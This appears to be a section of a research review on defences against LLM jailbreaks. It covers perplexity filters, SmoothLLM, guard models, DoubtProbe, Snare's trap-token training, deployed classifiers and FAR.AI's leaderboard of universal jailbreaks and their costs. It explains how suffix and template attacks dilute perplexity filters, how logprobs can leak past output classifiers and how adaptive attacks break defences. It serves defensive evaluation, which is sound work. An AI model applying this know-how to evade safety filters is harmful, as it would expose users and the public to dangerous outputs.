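The perplexity filter stopped none of the random-search jailbreaks, although it lowered the success rate of GCG on Vicuna-13B from 71% to 9%. The hand-written template probably explains the difference. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average logprob of −3 and suffix tokens −9.2. A request of 20 ordinary tokens followed by a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 446, compared with 20 for the request alone. If a 25-token suffix follows a 500-token template, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 27. A filter that examined short stretches of the prompt separately would avoid this dilution, but it would also stop more harmless prompts that contain code or serial numbers.

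SmoothLLM worked on Llama-3-8B and hardly at all on the other two models. In 2024, the template alone had been enough to jailbreak Vicuna-13B but not Llama-3-8B. Scrambling the suffix or hiding logprobs is therefore a good defence only where the attack needs the suffix. An average delay of nearly 39 seconds also makes SmoothLLM impractical for most services.

The better guard models blocked almost every attack, whether or not it depended on the suffix. Unlike hiding logprobs, their effectiveness doesn't depend on how the attacker found the prompt. The older Llama Guard missed many attacks, so the choice of guard matters. The comparison doesn't include how many harmless requests each guard blocked, and a guard that stops every attack may also be refusing too many of those.

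Du and colleagues also ran the search in this test for only five iterations, with up to five attempts, whereas the original allowed up to 10,000 rounds. An 85% success rate on Llama-3-8B after so little searching suggests that the attack started from a suffix that already worked. The results therefore show how well the defences work against known templates and suffixes, but are much weaker evidence about a long search that adapts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested by adapting their attacks.

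In *DoubtProbe*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that guard models tend to lag behind new kinds of prompt because they learn from known attacks. Their defence turns each request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone and checks whether anything important has been lost. A disguised request should come back incomplete. A second check reads the original prompt for harmful intent. Both checks run while the model writes its answer, and the system holds the answer back until they finish.

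DoubtProbe, using Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, lowered the average success rate over the attack benchmarks from 23.7% to 3.3%. It stopped nearly all the jailbreaks disguised as code, but 10.0% of the attacks in another collection still worked. It also blocked 1.9% of harmless requests. A filter's mistakes can affect any user, whereas only a minority of developers would miss logprobs if they were removed.

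### Snare: training the model to mislead the search

Snare leaves the logprobs available but trains the model so that an attacker who uses them to optimise a suffix either gets stuck or ends up with a suffix containing trap tokens, which the provider can recognise. Du and colleagues, who published the method in February 2026 as TrapSuffix and later renamed it, choose 100 trap tokens that seldom occur in ordinary text, such as a familiar word without its usual leading space.

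The training uses random suffixes. Let s be such a suffix, s′ a copy with a trap token in it, and L the negative logprob of the harmful opening that the attacker wants. A lower L is better for the attacker. The first two parts of the training objective are

$$\max\bigl(0,\;L(s')-L(s)+0.42\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad 2.0-L(s')$$

Training minimises both terms. The first makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than its neighbour, by a margin of 0.42. The second raises L for the trap suffix, so that reaching it doesn't produce a jailbreak. A third term adjusts the gradients so that they point towards trap tokens, and a fourth makes the model answer trap suffixes with something harmless that isn't a refusal. An attack that stops once the refusal phrases disappear will then stop too early. A last term preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

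Random search doesn't use gradients, and the 2024 version uses a judge to decide when to stop, so the third and fourth terms don't target it directly. The first two do, but they set less of a trap than the description suggests. Their sum is

$$\max\bigl(2.42-L(s),\;2.0-L(s')\bigr)$$

Making this small means raising L for both suffixes, while a difference of about 0.42 remains between them. The model learns to make the harmful opening less likely after any random suffix, with or without a trap token. A trap token makes that opening only about 1.5 times as likely as it would be without one. Much of Snare's effect may therefore come from something close to ordinary refusal training on prompts with random suffixes.

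The abstract gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but the results table gives 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. That figure excludes 109 jailbreaks that the researchers could trace by a trap token in the suffix. With those included, 124 of 1,500 attempts across five attacks and three models produced harmful answers, a rate of 8.3%. Without Snare, the average was 53%.

For random search, the success rate including traced jailbreaks fell from 85% to 5%. An attack designed to find suffixes that carry over to other models got harmful answers to 91 of 300 requests (30%), but its reported success rate was zero because all 91 suffixes contained trap tokens.

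Checking a prompt for trap tokens takes a fifth of a millisecond, so a provider could refuse every prompt that contains one, but this would also block some innocent prompts. On Vicuna-13B, it would have blocked at least a tenth of the ordinary instructions examined. The share was much smaller on the other two models.

Snare adds almost no overhead, using about 16 megabytes of extra memory on average, compared with 29 gigabytes for WildGuard. Its effect on the models' ordinary abilities was mixed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Vicuna-13B's accuracy fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, while the other models' accuracy fell by less than two points. On a science test, Qwen lost about four points and Llama gained six.

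Du and colleagues tested Snare against attackers who knew about it, but only with GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one experiment, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the trap tokens and avoided them. In another, the attacker knew all of them and ran GCG for up to 4,000 steps instead of 500. GCG never succeeded, even when its suffixes contained no trap tokens. This fits the view that the training makes the model resist random suffixes in general.

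The first experiment used only 25 requests, so its finding of no successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. GCG was also a weak attack to test against, since it had succeeded on only 28% of requests to the undefended Qwen model. A better test would run a long random search with a warm start and a template written for the defended model. R2D2 had also learned to resist suffixes, but it failed when researchers changed the format of the prompt. Du and colleagues say that attacks based purely on a prompt's meaning are outside Snare's scope.

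If Snare holds up in such a test, it would have a clear advantage over hiding logprobs, because developers could still use logprobs. It would also protect against suffix attacks that don't need the provider's logprobs. Suffixes optimised on the undefended model stopped working on the defended one.

### Classifiers around deployed models

Large providers now train their models to refuse harmful requests and also put classifiers around them. An input classifier can block a request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier can stop a harmful answer. Providers can also monitor the model's hidden reasoning or its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI put several layers of defence around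 ChatGPT Agent that July.

An input classifier can block harmful answers and also deprive a search of its signal. If it rejects a request before the model runs, the attacker gets no logprob or sampled text and learns only that something triggered the classifier. An output classifier acts later, so if the API has already returned the first token's logprob, the search can continue even though the attacker never receives a full answer. To prevent this, a provider that returns logprobs would have to withhold them until the output check was finished.

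Attackers can search against the classifiers themselves, as Davies and colleagues did. But *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, attributes the largest gains in robustness to targeted work such as separate classifiers. More capable models are only slightly harder to jailbreak, and all remain vulnerable.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI published the broadest recent comparison of deployed defences, a leaderboard, in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, such as role-play, encoded text and invented examples of earlier compliance. They combined these at random into 1,000 prompts, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They call the first method "random search", but it is unrelated to the suffix search of 2024 and doesn't adjust a prompt based on the model's answer.

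They tested the prompts on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and called a prompt a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain. The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of $58 and $278 each. The expert's prompts included 385 and 231. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. (The counts for the two weaker models are hard to square with a pool of 500 expert prompts unless most of them worked on Grok.)

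The prices depend on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok's weakest domain, cybersecurity. The full report gives a more careful estimate of $206, which allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The same method gives $307 for Gemini's cheapest domain and leaves the order of the models unchanged.

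Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for the two strong models this way would cost more than $14,200, if one exists. Finding none among 1,000 random combinations means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of combinations work. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work.

The researchers also sent each request without any jailbreak and recorded how often the API rejected it before the model could answer, which gives some evidence about input filters. The table shows these rates, averaged over the two sets of requests, next to the more careful cost estimates.

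| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost to break | Grok 4.5: blocked | Grok 4.5: cost to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 99% | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 |
| Chemical | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |
| Cyber | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |

On both models, the API blocked most requests only in biology, which was also the only domain where the random combinations included no universal jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 blocked every request in every domain and also resisted the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol resisted it in chemistry even though its API blocked only about 1% of requests, so an early block isn't the only effective defence.

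Errors by the automated judges may explain part of the biology result but are unlikely to explain all of it. In a check against human labels, the judges missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks, so a prompt that worked every time might score only 67%, below the threshold. But they also missed 27% of the successful explosives jailbreaks, and the researchers still found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both models.

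### Gemini 3.1 Pro and its missing logprobs

FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the model's logprobs had disappeared by April, and they were still missing when J_Kvt asked in August. Google was therefore almost certainly withholding them during the tests, yet FAR.AI still jailbroke the model for a few hundred dollars. This is direct evidence that withholding logprobs isn't enough to make a model hard to jailbreak.

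Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with reasoning on, didn't return logprobs either. At least three of the four models therefore gave attackers no access to probabilities, yet one of the three was far easier to break than the others, so access to probabilities can't explain that difference.

The tests don't show that withholding logprobs was useless for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they left out every attack that repeatedly queries a model and adapts to its responses. Timm and colleagues excluded these attacks, which include GCG, because they cost too much to run at this scale, but note that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A suffix search guided by logprobs might have jailbroken Gemini at even lower cost, or jailbroken the two models that withstood the tests.

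Anthropic had recently repaired Claude Fable 5 when FAR.AI tested it. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted the model in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later.

With the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a model should resist with defences already in commercial use. The accompanying recommendations cover input and output filters, monitoring of reasoning and internal activations, training models to put developers' instructions above users', and testing combinations of jailbreaks. Neither the standard nor the recommendations mention logprobs, so a provider could return 20 logprobs per token and still meet the standard.
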